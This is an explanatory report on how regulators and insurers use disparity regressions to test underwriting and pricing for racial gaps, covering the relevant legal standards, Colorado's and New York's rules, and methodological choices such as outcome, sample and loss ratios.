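# Regression Tests for Racial Disparity in Insurance Underwriting and Pricing

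## What the test measures

Insurers in the United States decide whom to cover, and at what price, with statistical models that use more and more consumer data. Race is seldom an input, but the results can still differ between racial groups. Regulators and insurers have begun to look for such differences with a disparity regression, an equation fitted to past decisions. It estimates how far an outcome such as an approval or a premium differs between groups of customers who are alike in other chosen respects. The main result for each group is a single number, called the gap. Its meaning depends on how insurers set prices and on what the law counts as discrimination.

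### How prices differ by race when the model never sees race

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to offer an applicant a policy and, in life insurance, which risk class to assign. In pricing, it uses that class and other facts to set the premium. It bases both decisions on a forecast of what the customer will cost. The insurer charges applicants more if they seem likely to cost more and, past some point, makes no offer. Life insurers have long made this forecast from the traditional underwriting factors, which are medical history, family history and prescription records. Auto insurers use age, driving record, car and place of residence. Many insurers now also use external consumer data, such as credit history or purchasing habits, which comes from outside the traditional application.

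*Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), written for the Casualty Actuarial Society, explains that insurers generally do not collect data on race. But other inputs vary with race, so a model that uses them can produce average prices that differ by race. Suppose an auto insurer charges drivers under 25 $200 a month and everyone else $120, and that 20% of its White customers and 40% of its Black customers are under 25. White customers then pay $136 on average and Black customers $152, a difference of $16, even though the insurer does not consider race and charges drivers of the same age the same price.

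Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found the same pattern in real prices from North Carolina. They collected average auto premiums for one standardized driver, with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, and assigned them to about 1.85 million registered voters by ZIP code, age group and gender. Because the driver's record, credit and car stay the same, premiums can differ by race only through ZIP code, age group and gender. Asian, Black and Hispanic voters still had higher average premiums than White voters.

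Age does predict accidents, but sometimes an input is a poor measure of what matters. Chibanda recounts a case from health care, where the company Optum used an algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm left out race but used past medical costs as an input. Black patients typically spent less on care than White patients, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. On paper, a gap from a faulty measure like this one looks the same as a gap from a sound predictor.

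### Three legal ideas of discrimination

Disparate treatment, or differential treatment, means treating people less favorably because of their race. A surcharge for Black customers would be a clear example. Deliberately using a proxy for race also qualifies, as in Chibanda's example of redlining. The Federal Housing Administration's 1934 underwriting manual had no rating factor named race, but it called for protection from "adverse influences", which included "inharmonious racial groups".

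Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A claim has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that the practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant then answers that the practice is necessary to a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest without the effect. The idea dates from a 1971 employment case, in which the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power for requiring a high school diploma and a series of tests for better-paid jobs that did not need them. Chibanda reported that, as of 2022, nobody had won a disparate-impact suit against an insurer.

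Insurance law has its own standard, unfair discrimination, which is the one actuaries know best. Most state rating laws let regulators reject rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory", according to slides from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, NAIC (2024), the body of state insurance regulators. Under the NAIC's model rating law, rates are unfairly discriminatory where "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". "Discriminate" here only means to distinguish between risks. The invented insurer may charge young drivers $80 more if they cost $80 more, regardless of the effect on racial averages. An insurer that charged extra for red cars without data to support it would break the rule even if every racial group owned red cars at the same rate.

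Taken alone, this standard would allow an insurer to set rates by race itself if race predicted claims. But state lawmakers have widely barred race as a rating factor "without regard to actuarial soundness", in the NAIC's words, though Chibanda's survey of auto insurance laws found that some states restrict the use of race only for renewals or cancellations.

Whether a race-blind model that produces a racial gap is lawful therefore depends on the legal standard applied. The invented insurer's age rule involves no disparate treatment, and it passes the unfair discrimination standard if prices match costs. It could still face a disparate-impact claim, which would depend on the insurer's claims data and on whether another pricing method could predict costs equally well with a smaller racial gap.

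Disparate impact is itself in dispute at the federal level. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long contained an "effects test" for it. In a notice dated April 22, 2026, posted on its web page *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test and declared that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, point out that the rule does not settle what the act prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the act to cover disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of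 Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

Housing law is moving in the same direction. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) has proposed to remove its 2013 disparate-impact rule. Two insurance trade groups sued over the rule soon after it appeared, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026). But states are the main regulators of insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, state insurance law prevails over a conflicting federal law that does not specifically concern insurance, so the federal retreat does not by itself stop a state from requiring insurers to test.

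### The regression

In words, the basic equation is:

**outcome = constant + (gap × group) + controls + residual**

In symbols, for customer *i*:

**Yᵢ = a + g·Gᵢ + b₁·X₁ᵢ + b₂·X₂ᵢ + … + eᵢ**

*Y* is the outcome, such as the monthly premium. *G* is a dummy variable equal to 1 if the customer is Black and 0 if the customer is White. The group coded 0, by custom White customers, is the reference group, to which the equation compares every other group. With more than two groups, the analyst includes a dummy for each group except the reference group. Each *X* is a control variable, a factor that the analyst wants to hold constant. The residual *e* is the part of a customer's outcome that the rest of the equation doesn't account for. The ordinary form of the regression uses the values of *a*, *g* and the *b*s that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

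Those multipliers are the coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in its variable when the other variables are held fixed. Since *G* is either 0 or 1, its coefficient *g* is the difference in the outcome between the two groups when the other variables are equal.

Suppose the invented insurer also adds $10 a month in certain ZIP codes, where 10% of White customers and 60% of Black customers live, with the same shares in both age groups. With no controls in the equation, *a* is $137, the average White premium, and *g* is $21, the raw gap. Adding a control for being under 25 means the equation compares drivers in the same age group, and *g* drops to $5, the adjusted gap. The $5 comes from the ZIP code surcharge, which Black customers are 50 percentage points more likely to pay. Controlling for those ZIP codes as well reduces *g* to zero without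 changing what any customer pays.

The North Carolina premiums behave in the same way. Xin and colleagues regressed them on the race that voters had reported themselves, with White voters as the reference group, and then added controls in two steps:

| Gap in monthly premium relative to White voters | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $2.04 | $2.66 | $3.55 |
| Age group and gender | $1.40 | $2.55 | $1.49 |
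| Also local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.18 | $1.74 | $1.08 |

Controlling for age and gender removes more than half of the Hispanic gap. The Black gap barely changes until neighborhood variables are added, and most of it remains even then.

Estimates like these would vary somewhat from one sample of customers to another, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. It is used to calculate the p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimated gap at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. An estimated gap of $5 with a standard error of $2 lies 2.5 standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.01, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. With a standard error of $4, the p-value for the same $5 gap is about 0.21, and chance could easily explain it. With millions of policies, even a gap of a few cents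 can have a small p-value, so a small p-value does not mean that the gap is large.

In *Explainable Fairness*, a set of slides from the auditing consultancy ORCAA, O'Neil (2022) writes out the equation for auto insurance with race, the car's Bluebook value and the driver's FICO credit score as the explanatory variables. If the coefficient on race is very small or not statistically significant, the analyst can stop. Otherwise, O'Neil writes, there is "an unexplained disparity in outcomes". Here "unexplained" means only that car value and credit score do not account for the gap.

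Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in pay discrimination suits, where plaintiffs regress salary on sex and "legitimate" factors such as education and experience, then argue that discrimination explains the remaining pay gap between men and women. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for judges, discusses this use of regression alongside *EEOC v. Sears*, in which a federal appeals court called regression an accepted method of proof but upheld the rejection of the government's regressions because they did not reflect how Sears hired people.

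A raw gap is evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim against an insurer, but neither a raw nor an adjusted gap translates directly into a legal finding. An adjusted gap comes closer to measuring unfair discrimination if all the controls are factors that bear on cost. However, because the equation includes premiums but not claims, it cannot show on its own whether prices track expected losses. When the model leaves out race, the size of *g* does not show whether someone deliberately chose a proxy for it.

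### The full test and its origin in lending

A full test has four stages. First, the analyst infers each person's race from their name and address, because the insurer never asked for it. The analyst then uses the regression to estimate the gap for each group and checks whether that gap is both statistically significant, usually meaning a p-value below 0.05, and large enough to meet a set threshold. That threshold is 5% in Colorado's draft rule for life insurers, as summarized in Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). If the gap meets both criteria, the insurer must trace which variables in the model contribute to it.

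The test's design comes from fair-lending supervision, the routine inspection of banks for discrimination in credit. The Justice Department brought its first major lending-discrimination suit in 1992, against Decatur Federal Savings and Loan of Atlanta, according to the GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The department used statistical techniques in its investigation. That year the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston released a much-disputed study that reported evidence of discrimination against minority mortgage applicants.

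*Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) gives an insider's account of the procedure the Federal Reserve had established by 2000. A computer program matched each minority application with similar non-minority ones and compared the approvals. If the disparity was large enough to matter and statistically significant, preferably at the 5% level, examiners could pull loan files and regress the lender's decision on race and the lender's own underwriting factors, using logistic regression because the outcome was yes or no.

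Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race. The law generally forbids lenders to ask about race for most other credit, so regulators have inferred it, most prominently in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over auto loans. Xin and colleagues note that critics questioned whether such estimates could support actions with large legal and financial consequences. Insurers don't usually know their customers' race either, so they use the same technique and face the same objection. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that every regulated lender in their sample had a dedicated fair-lending unit but that firms' testing methods varied widely. Some of the same expertise is used in insurance. Actuarial Review's *Bias, Risk and Regulation* reported in 2023 that O'Neil's consultancy was working with insurance departments to test for bias.

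In the lending procedure, the Federal Reserve's examiners read the files of rejected applicants after the regression. In the examination that Calem and Longhofer studied, the regression suggested a strong possibility of illegal discrimination, but the files revealed legitimate, if somewhat idiosyncratic, reasons for the denials. The four stages of the insurance test do not require a file review, and a large gap leads instead to more statistics on the model's variables.

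## The rules that call for the test

The Colorado Division of Insurance included a step-by-step version of the test in a draft regulation in September 2023 but has not adopted the regulation. New York expects insurers to look for disparities but lets them choose the method, and other states call for testing in more general terms. Under Colorado's draft, a large enough racial gap can force an insurer to change its model, whereas New York's guidance first gives the insurer a chance to justify the gap.

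### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Colorado's draft carries out a 2021 act, *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices*, which is section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's statutes. The Colorado General Assembly found that external consumer data could make underwriting simpler and faster, but that the data's accuracy varied greatly and its use could make insurance harder for protected groups to get or afford.

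The act bars unfair discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits in any insurance practice, from marketing to claims. A separate clause bars insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates. That clause operates "pursuant to rules" that the state's insurance commissioner must write. Under the act's definition, unfair discrimination includes the use of external data or a model when three conditions hold:

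1. The data or model has "a correlation to race" or to another protected trait.
2. Its use leads to a "disproportionately negative outcome" for the group.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which takes in "losses and costs for underwriting".

None of the three elements of the 2021 definition depends on the insurer's intent. The first two describe a disparity, much like the opening step of a disparate-impact claim. The third adds the actuarial principle that prices may differ where costs differ. Colorado's older rating law, section 10-4-403 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, already applies the same cost standard as the NAIC's model law. An insurer can break that law without any racial disparity, but the 2021 definition requires both a disparity and a poor match with cost.

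The definition might apply to the $10 surcharge that the invented auto insurer adds in certain ZIP codes. The act lists location as external consumer data, and the surcharge correlates with race and adds $5 to the gap in average premiums. If drivers in those ZIP codes cost the insurer $10 more a month, it can argue that the whole $5 matches its losses. If they cost only $4 more, $3 of the $5 has no basis in cost. The act gives no method for this calculation and no figure for how far an outcome may differ from cost before the correlation stops being "reasonable".

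Lawmakers left the testing method to the commissioner, who must write separate rules for each type of insurance after public meetings with insurers, consumer representatives and others. The rules must provide a way for insurers to show, "to the extent practicable", that they have tested their data and models. They must also give insurers a reasonable time to fix a problem and let them use data sources that the Division has already assessed and cleared.

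The act does not require insurers to ask customers their race. It also does not require life insurers to test medical or family history that bears directly on mortality, unless a model combines that information with external data. Material that insurers give the Division is confidential. The commissioner can use it in an enforcement case and publish aggregated figures, but private plaintiffs cannot subpoena it or use it as evidence.

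### The 2023 draft for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance. It released its draft testing regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, on September 27, 2023, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). Mayer Brown reported that the Division scheduled a stakeholder meeting for October 19. The draft covers only race and ethnicity, although the act protects many traits.

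The draft's testing requirement applies to decisions in which a life insurer, or a vendor acting for it, used external consumer data. The draft's examples of such data include credit scores, court records, purchasing habits, data from internet-connected devices and any risk score built from these sources. An insurer that relies only on traditional underwriting factors does not have to test its decisions. Those factors include answers on the application, prescription history, driving records, felony convictions that bear directly on mortality, and data from MIB, an exchange through which life insurers share information about applicants' health.

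The insurer first uses BIFSG to estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who has applied since it began using external data. BIFSG combines first name, surname and address. The draft has four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander (API) and White. It has no category for Native American or multiracial applicants.

**Testing approvals and premiums.** The insurer then runs two disparity regressions. One covers all these applicants and the other covers the people to whom it issued policies:

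| | Approval test | Premium test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of face amount |
| Regression | Logistic | Linear |
| Groups compared with White customers | Hispanic, Black, API | Hispanic, Black, API |
| Permitted control variables | Policy type, face amount, age, gender, tobacco use | The same five |
| Significance threshold | p-value below 0.05 | p-value below 0.05 |
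| Magnitude threshold | 5 percentage points | 5% above the average for all policies |

The face amount is the sum the insurer pays when the customer dies. Policy type means permanent or term insurance and, for term insurance, the number of years. The insurer may include any of the five controls but does not have to. Medical history is not on the list, so the regressions can compare a healthy applicant with a sick one of the same age.

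For the approval test, if *p* is an applicant's probability of approval, the logistic regression is:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + g₁·Hispanic + g₂·Black + g₃·API + controls**

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of approval. Because few people can judge a gap in log odds, the draft has insurers convert each *g* into a marginal effect, the change in the probability of approval associated with belonging to the group. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and the five controls make no difference. The odds are 9 to 1 for White applicants and 5.25 to 1 for Black applicants, so the coefficient *g₂* is about −0.54 and the marginal effect is −6 percentage points. If the p-value is below 0.05, the insurer has to continue to the variable test. If the insurer approved 86% of Black applicants instead, the gap would be 4 points and the insurer could stop,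 however small the p-value.

The draft doesn't specify which group the difference must favor for this threshold to apply. Read literally, it would also require an insurer to continue testing if it approved API applicants 5 percentage points more often than White applicants.

For premiums, the regression compares each group with White customers, but the 5% magnitude threshold is measured from the average for all policies. A $500,000 policy that costs $600 a year has a rate of $1.20 per $1,000. Suppose that $1.20 is the insurer's overall average, that White customers pay $1.17 on average, and that Black customers, who hold three-eighths of the policies, pay $1.25. The Black rate is 6.8% above the White rate but only 4.2% above the overall average, so the insurer could stop there. The draft does not specify whether to apply the threshold to a group's plain average or to one adjusted for the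 controls.

If either gap meets both thresholds, the insurer must run the variable test on that outcome. It fits one regression with all its external data (ECDIS) and traditional underwriting factors, then a second that adds dummies for inferred race, and compares each external variable's coefficient in the two. "If any ECDIS variable exhibits a difference", the draft treats that variable, and the model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory. The draft sets no minimum difference, so a coefficient that moves from 0.300 to 0.299 would count. A change in a traditional factor's coefficient has no consequence.

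**Remediation.** The insurer must then "immediately take reasonable steps" to fix the outcome, and must test again to show that the fix worked. The draft sets no deadline, although the act calls for rules that set a reasonable period.

Each year the insurer would send the Division a report listing the name and version of each model, the number of applications and policies tested, its reasons for leaving any out, the share in each inferred group, the controls it used and the gaps it found. If the insurer reached the variable test, it would also report the coefficients and describe the remedy. The first reports, due April 1, 2024, would have covered data through the end of 2023. Each later test would add another year of applications to the same pool. An insurer that failed to comply could face civil penalties or lose its license.

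The insurer never compares its decisions with its losses in this sequence, which makes the draft stricter than the act it is meant to carry out. The act's third condition concerns outcomes that go beyond what losses and costs would justify, but neither regression includes death claims or mortality rates. Under the draft, a credit variable whose coefficient moves fails whether it accurately predicts early death or predicts nothing. The variable test does include traditional factors, which an insurer could argue stand in for mortality risk. However, those factors enter only after the gap has triggered that test, and they do not show how many deaths the external variable itself predicts.

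### The life insurers' counterproposal

Life insurers objected mainly to the level of detail in Colorado's approach. Brian Bayerle, a senior actuary at their trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), called it "extremely prescriptive" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. He saw little benefit for consumers in the data and testing it would require. The ACLI presented a complete alternative regulation on June 17, 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

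The ACLI's text gives insurers more freedom in three of the choices that the Division had fixed. Xin and colleagues report that insurers could choose more freely which control variables to include and which outcomes to test. They could also infer race with BIFSG, BISG or another approved method. On how to infer race, the text refers insurers to frequently asked questions that the Division was to publish, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) asked when they would appear.

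A fourth change, as Xin and colleagues describe it, is that the ACLI's regression includes the output of the insurer's own model as an explanatory variable. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and the insurer approves everyone who scores at least 40. Black applicants have lower scores on average, so the insurer approves fewer of them, and the Division's regression would show the gap. The gap disappears in the ACLI's regression, which compares applicants with the same score, because they all get the same decision. The ACLI's regression can detect only disparities that arise outside the model, for instance if underwriters overrule low scores more often for White applicants.

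A test like that could be useful for checking the underwriters, but it is hard to reconcile with the act, which mainly addresses the effects of external data and the models that use it. If a model's score produced the entire gap, the ACLI's regression could still show no gap.

In a July 2024 letter to the commissioner, the Academy, which represents actuaries in all fields, asked whether "model outcome" in the formula meant the result of the algorithm. If so, it pointed out, the model might already contain the control variables, in which case the regression would count them twice. The Academy welcomed the freedom to choose an inference method and suggested that insurers try several. It also wanted the follow-up to look for variables that contribute "materially" to a disparity, which would let insurers disregard trivial ones.

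In its letter, the American Academy of Actuaries also questioned whether testing should start with a regression. Life insurance is voluntary, unlike most auto insurance, so a company may have too few applications in Colorado to produce a statistically significant result. After a stakeholder meeting on September 3, the Academy wrote again to ask for a provision on sample size. It agreed with participants who thought premiums were generally a poor outcome to test, since many things besides the model affect them. It also urged the ACLI to revise its proposal so that everyone could work from the same text.

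The ACLI's text is a proposal from the companies that would have to run the test, not an official revision, and the Division has not adopted its looser terms. Xin and colleagues' appendix on Colorado's framework, including BIFSG and the five controls, describes the Division's own draft of September 2023. They discuss the ACLI's text only in a footnote, as an "industry-proposed alternative".

### Where Colorado's rules stand

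The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, a separate regulation under the act, covers how insurers manage external data and models. It took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and an amendment extended it to private auto insurers and health benefit plans on October 15, 2025. An insurer's board or a board committee must oversee the governance program, and staff must keep an inventory of every external data source and model, monitor how the models perform and document how they choose vendors. An insurer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for it. For auto insurers, external consumer data includes telematics, the driving data that a device or phone collects.

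Each insurer that uses external data files an annual report, and an officer must attest that the company complies or submit a plan to correct the problem. Life insurers have filed since December 2024, and the first full reports from auto and health insurers were due on July 1, 2026. Section 5.A.11 of the rule requires the report to describe the quantitative testing the insurer carried out, including its method, assumptions and results.

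But the Colorado Division of Insurance has not yet told insurers which tests to run. Life insurers asked what to write, and in October 2024 the Division issued Bulletin B-10.004, which excused them from describing the tests in their reports. In the October 22, 2025 version, *Concerning the Quantitative Testing Reporting Requirement for Life Insurers* (2025), the waiver covered only the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and the Division expected later reports to describe the tests. It dropped that expectation when it reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers, and for each type of insurance it lasts until the Division adopts testing rules. The Division does not appear to have adopted any by early December 2026.

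Colorado insurers are still subject to the act's general ban on unfair discrimination, and the commissioner can investigate any model. The missing rules matter more for the ban on discriminatory use of external data, which operates through rules, and for the duty to fix problems. The governance regulation ties that duty to discrimination "detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". The Division has not established any such requirements yet, so an insurer can comply with the regulation without ever calculating a racial gap.

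### New York's three-step assessment

New York took a looser approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which its Department of Financial Services issued in July 2024. A circular letter sets out how a regulator reads existing law and what it expects of companies. This one covers the use of external consumer data and AI in underwriting and pricing for insurance generally, and it describes an assessment in three steps:

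1. The insurer checks whether its use of the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If there is no initial evidence of one, it can stop.
2. If there is, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds none, it should change how it uses the data or model and assess the new version.
3. If it does have an explanation, the insurer searches for another variable or method that would meet its business needs with a less discriminatory effect. If one exists, it should switch.

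The sequence closely follows the three steps of a disparate-impact claim, except that the insurer carries out every step itself. It also lets the insurer justify a disparity, an option Colorado's draft omits. An insurer whose credit variable predicts deaths well could offer that as an explanation at the second step, though it would still have to look for an alternative.

The letter encourages insurers to use several measures but does not prescribe a regression. Its examples include the approval ratio, the odds of denial, marginal effects, standardized differences in averages, and tests of statistical significance. The same result can look quite different depending on the measure. In the example of an insurer that approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the approval ratio of 0.93 looks close to equal, but the odds of denial are 1.7 times as high for Black applicants.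 The marginal effect of 6 percentage points would exceed Colorado's limit. New York sets no limit for any of the measures, so each insurer has to decide when a disparity is large enough to move on to the second step, and be ready to defend that decision to the department.

The letter's wording also allows for both raw and adjusted gaps. Measuring an effect on "similarly situated" customers requires control variables, since the insurer has to define which customers are alike, while measuring an effect on a protected class as a whole does not. Xin and colleagues note that the department does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected traits for this purpose alone. Insurers may use the data they have, or class membership that can be "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies", which would allow BIFSG without requiring it.

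### Federal lending rules and other states

Removing the effects test from Regulation B in 2026 does not change either state's approach. That regulation governs credit, whereas Colorado's own definition depends on outcomes and New York's letter is based on the state's insurance law. The indirect effect is harder to judge, but if lenders cut back their testing, insurers may have fewer established practices to draw on.

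The NAIC has worked toward a common approach that is broader than either state's and much less specific about statistics. In its December 2023 model bulletin, which states can adopt as their own guidance, the NAIC calls on insurers to test and validate AI systems for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination. In 2026 it has been piloting an evaluation tool with a group of states. Examiners use the tool's questionnaires to ask insurers how widely they use AI, how they govern it, how their high-risk models work and what data those models use. The answers could help examiners find out whether a company tests for racial gaps, but the tool does not include a disparity regression or a threshold.

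According to a summary on JD Supra, the Connecticut Insurance Department's guidance, *Bulletin MC 25*, is based in part on the state's existing law against unfair insurance practices, and the department expects insurers to test and retest their data and models for bias. The state has now proposed going further, with continuing tests of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026). Insurers would also need a way to halt actions that an AI system takes without authorization.

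## Choosing the outcome, the sample and the type of regression

Colorado's draft fixes two outcomes for life insurers, approval and premium per $1,000 of face amount, while New York leaves the choice to the insurer. An insurer can have no gap on one outcome and a large gap on another. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, therefore advise auditors to match the outcome to the regulatory question and to settle on it before they look at the data. The main candidates are:

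| Outcome | What a gap means | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | One group gets fewer offers | Worse terms for people who are approved |
| Risk class | One group gets worse classes | Denials, and how much each class costs |
| Model's score | The model rates one group as riskier | Underwriters' decisions, and whether the score changes any decision |
| Premium | One group pays more in total | People who were denied or did not buy, and differences in the amount of cover |
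| Premium per $1,000 of cover | One group pays more for the same amount of cover | People who were denied or did not buy, and differences between products |
| Claims divided by premium | One group gets less back for each dollar it pays | People who were denied or did not buy, and price gaps that match costs |

### Approvals, risk classes and scores

An insurer could approve 90% of both White and Black applicants but put most of the White customers in its preferred class and most of the Black customers in its more expensive standard class. A regression on approvals would miss this gap, which a regression on risk class would find. Because risk classes are ranked categories, the analyst can use ordered logistic regression or reduce the classes to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the applicant got the preferred class.

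Both approval and risk class are usually final decisions, which can combine a model's recommendation with an underwriter's judgment. Suppose a model recommends approving 90 of 100 White applicants and 84 of 100 Black applicants. Underwriters review the denials and reverse one for a White applicant and five for Black applicants. The final approval rates are 91% and 89%, so the insurer passes Colorado's 5-point threshold, even though the model's recommendations alone had a 6-point gap and would have failed. Underwriters can also create a gap that was not in the model's recommendations, and removing external data from the model would not fix that.

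Testing the model's score separates the model's effect from the underwriters'. But a gap in scores may not affect applicants. For example, if the insurer approves everyone who scores at least 40, a gap between group averages of 80 and 90 may not change any decisions. The final decision matters most to applicants, while the score is more useful for finding a fault in the model, so an insurer that uses both a model and underwriters has good reason to test both the score and the decision.

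The test also has to use the right company's decisions. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) pointed out that the draft's definitions appear to cover reinsurers, which insure other insurers. A reinsurer may assess an individual applicant to decide whether to share the risk, but its offer goes to the insurer and does not change the applicant's premium. The Academy wanted only the company that sells the policy to run the test.

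### Premiums and the products behind them

Total premium is a misleading outcome in life insurance because people buy different amounts of cover. A customer who pays $325 a year for $250,000 of cover pays less in total than one who pays $600 for $500,000, but more per $1,000 of cover ($1.30 against $1.20). Colorado's draft avoids this problem by using the price per $1,000. However, if the insurer adds a flat fee to every policy, the fee raises that price more for smaller policies. A $60 fee adds 24 cents per $1,000 to the $250,000 policy and 12 cents to the $500,000 one, so a group that buys smaller policies would appear to pay more unless the regression controls for face amount.

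The American Academy of Actuaries objected that life premiums depend on much besides the model, such as the type of product. The draft puts all permanent life insurance in one category, and the Academy's 2023 letter explained that this mixes whole life policies, which carry guarantees, with universal life policies, which do not. Whole life policies range from those with full medical underwriting to "final expense" policies with much less. These products have different expected death rates and prices per $1,000 of coverage. If Black customers bought more final expense policies, the regression could find a premium gap even if the insurer charged everyone the same price for the same product.

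The Academy suggested testing approvals and premiums within the type of policy each person applied for, which answers much of the objection and keeps the premium test. If Colorado tested only approvals, an insurer could approve every Black applicant on worse terms and still pass. Testing risk class instead of premiums would still guard against this and would leave out most of the pricing that happens after underwriting.

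### Who is in the sample

A premium regression can include only people who pay a premium, so it leaves out those the insurer denied and those who turned down an offer. This sample selection can hide a racial gap because the people facing the highest prices are often the most likely to drop out.

Suppose a life insurer receives 100 White and 100 Black applications and approves them all. It offers 60 of the White applicants a rate of $1.00 per $1,000 and the other 40 a rate of $1.50. It offers 40 of the Black applicants $1.00, another 40 $1.50 and the remaining 20 $3.00. The results depend on whether those 20 people buy:

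| | Everyone buys | The 20 applicants offered $3.00 do not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Average White rate | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Average Black rate | $1.60 | $1.25 |
| Average for all policies | $1.40 | $1.22 |
| Black rate compared with the average for all policies | 14% higher | 2% higher |
| Approval gap | None | None |

If everyone buys, the insurer exceeds Colorado's 5% threshold for premiums. If the 20 applicants don't buy, it passes both of Colorado's tests, although it made the same offers. If it had denied those 20 people instead, the approval regression would have shown a gap of 20 percentage points. Testing the premiums the insurer offered, rather than those customers paid, would reveal the problem unless the insurer denied the applicants outright.

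The District of Columbia's insurance regulator, DISB (2024), collected quotes as well as premiums and losses from 23 auto insurers for 2019 to 2021. But the main finding in DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* concerns drivers "who have obtained" insurance. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Black drivers in this group paid an average of $1,031 a year and White drivers paid $705. Those averages leave out anyone who went without insurance because the quotes were too high.

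Auditors can avoid selection by purchase if they request quotes for invented customers. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, compared prices for pairs of profiles that differed in only one attribute. It also measured availability as the share of profiles for which each company appeared among the offers on a comparison site. A test of price alone would miss the difference in treatment if a company declined to quote for some drivers but offered equal prices to the rest.

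Invented customers have drawbacks too. Huang and Hooker used quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for one standard driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. They caution that the quotes are not premiums that people paid. Because every profile has excellent credit, the quotes cannot show whether the insurers' use of credit history widens the racial gap. An audit needs a range of profiles that resembles the insurer's real customers, and Huang and Hooker recommend drawing the profiles from the insurer's portfolio.

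The dates of the sample also matter. In its 2023 letter, the Academy asked whether Colorado's first test would cover all policies issued since the 2021 act and still in force. Such a sample would leave out people who dropped their policies, perhaps because they could no longer afford them.

### Matching premiums to claims

The unfair discrimination standard requires comparing premiums with the cost of coverage. One measure that does this is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 on average and White drivers pay $1,000. If their claims average $720 and $600, both groups have a loss ratio of 60%, and their premiums differ in proportion to their claims. If both groups' claims average $600, the loss ratio for Black drivers falls to 50%, so they pay more relative to their claims than White drivers do. The analyst can use the loss ratio as the outcome,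 or keep the premium as the outcome and control for expected claims.

Economists call this kind of comparison an outcome test. Becker proposed it in 1993 as a way to judge decisions by how well they turn out, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018). Researchers have since used it to study policing and lending. Its main weakness, called infra-marginality, is that it compares group averages, while a decision rule operates at a cutoff.

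Suppose a life insurer approves anyone with an expected death rate below 5 per 1,000 a year. Half of its approved White applicants have a rate of 1 and half have a rate of 4, for an average of 2.5. Among approved Black applicants, a quarter have a rate of 1 and three-quarters have a rate of 4, for an average of 3.25. The insurer used the same cutoff for everyone, but comparing the averages would suggest that it held Black applicants to a looser standard.

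Loss ratios can mislead in a similar way when policies have fixed costs. If an insurer charges every driver their expected claims plus $200 for expenses, a group with expected claims of $600 per driver has a loss ratio of 75% and a group with $800 has a ratio of 80%, even though both prices match costs exactly. Individual loss ratios also vary widely, because most drivers make no claim in a given year and have a ratio of zero. Analysts therefore usually divide a group's total claims by its total premiums.

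### Colorado's auto data call

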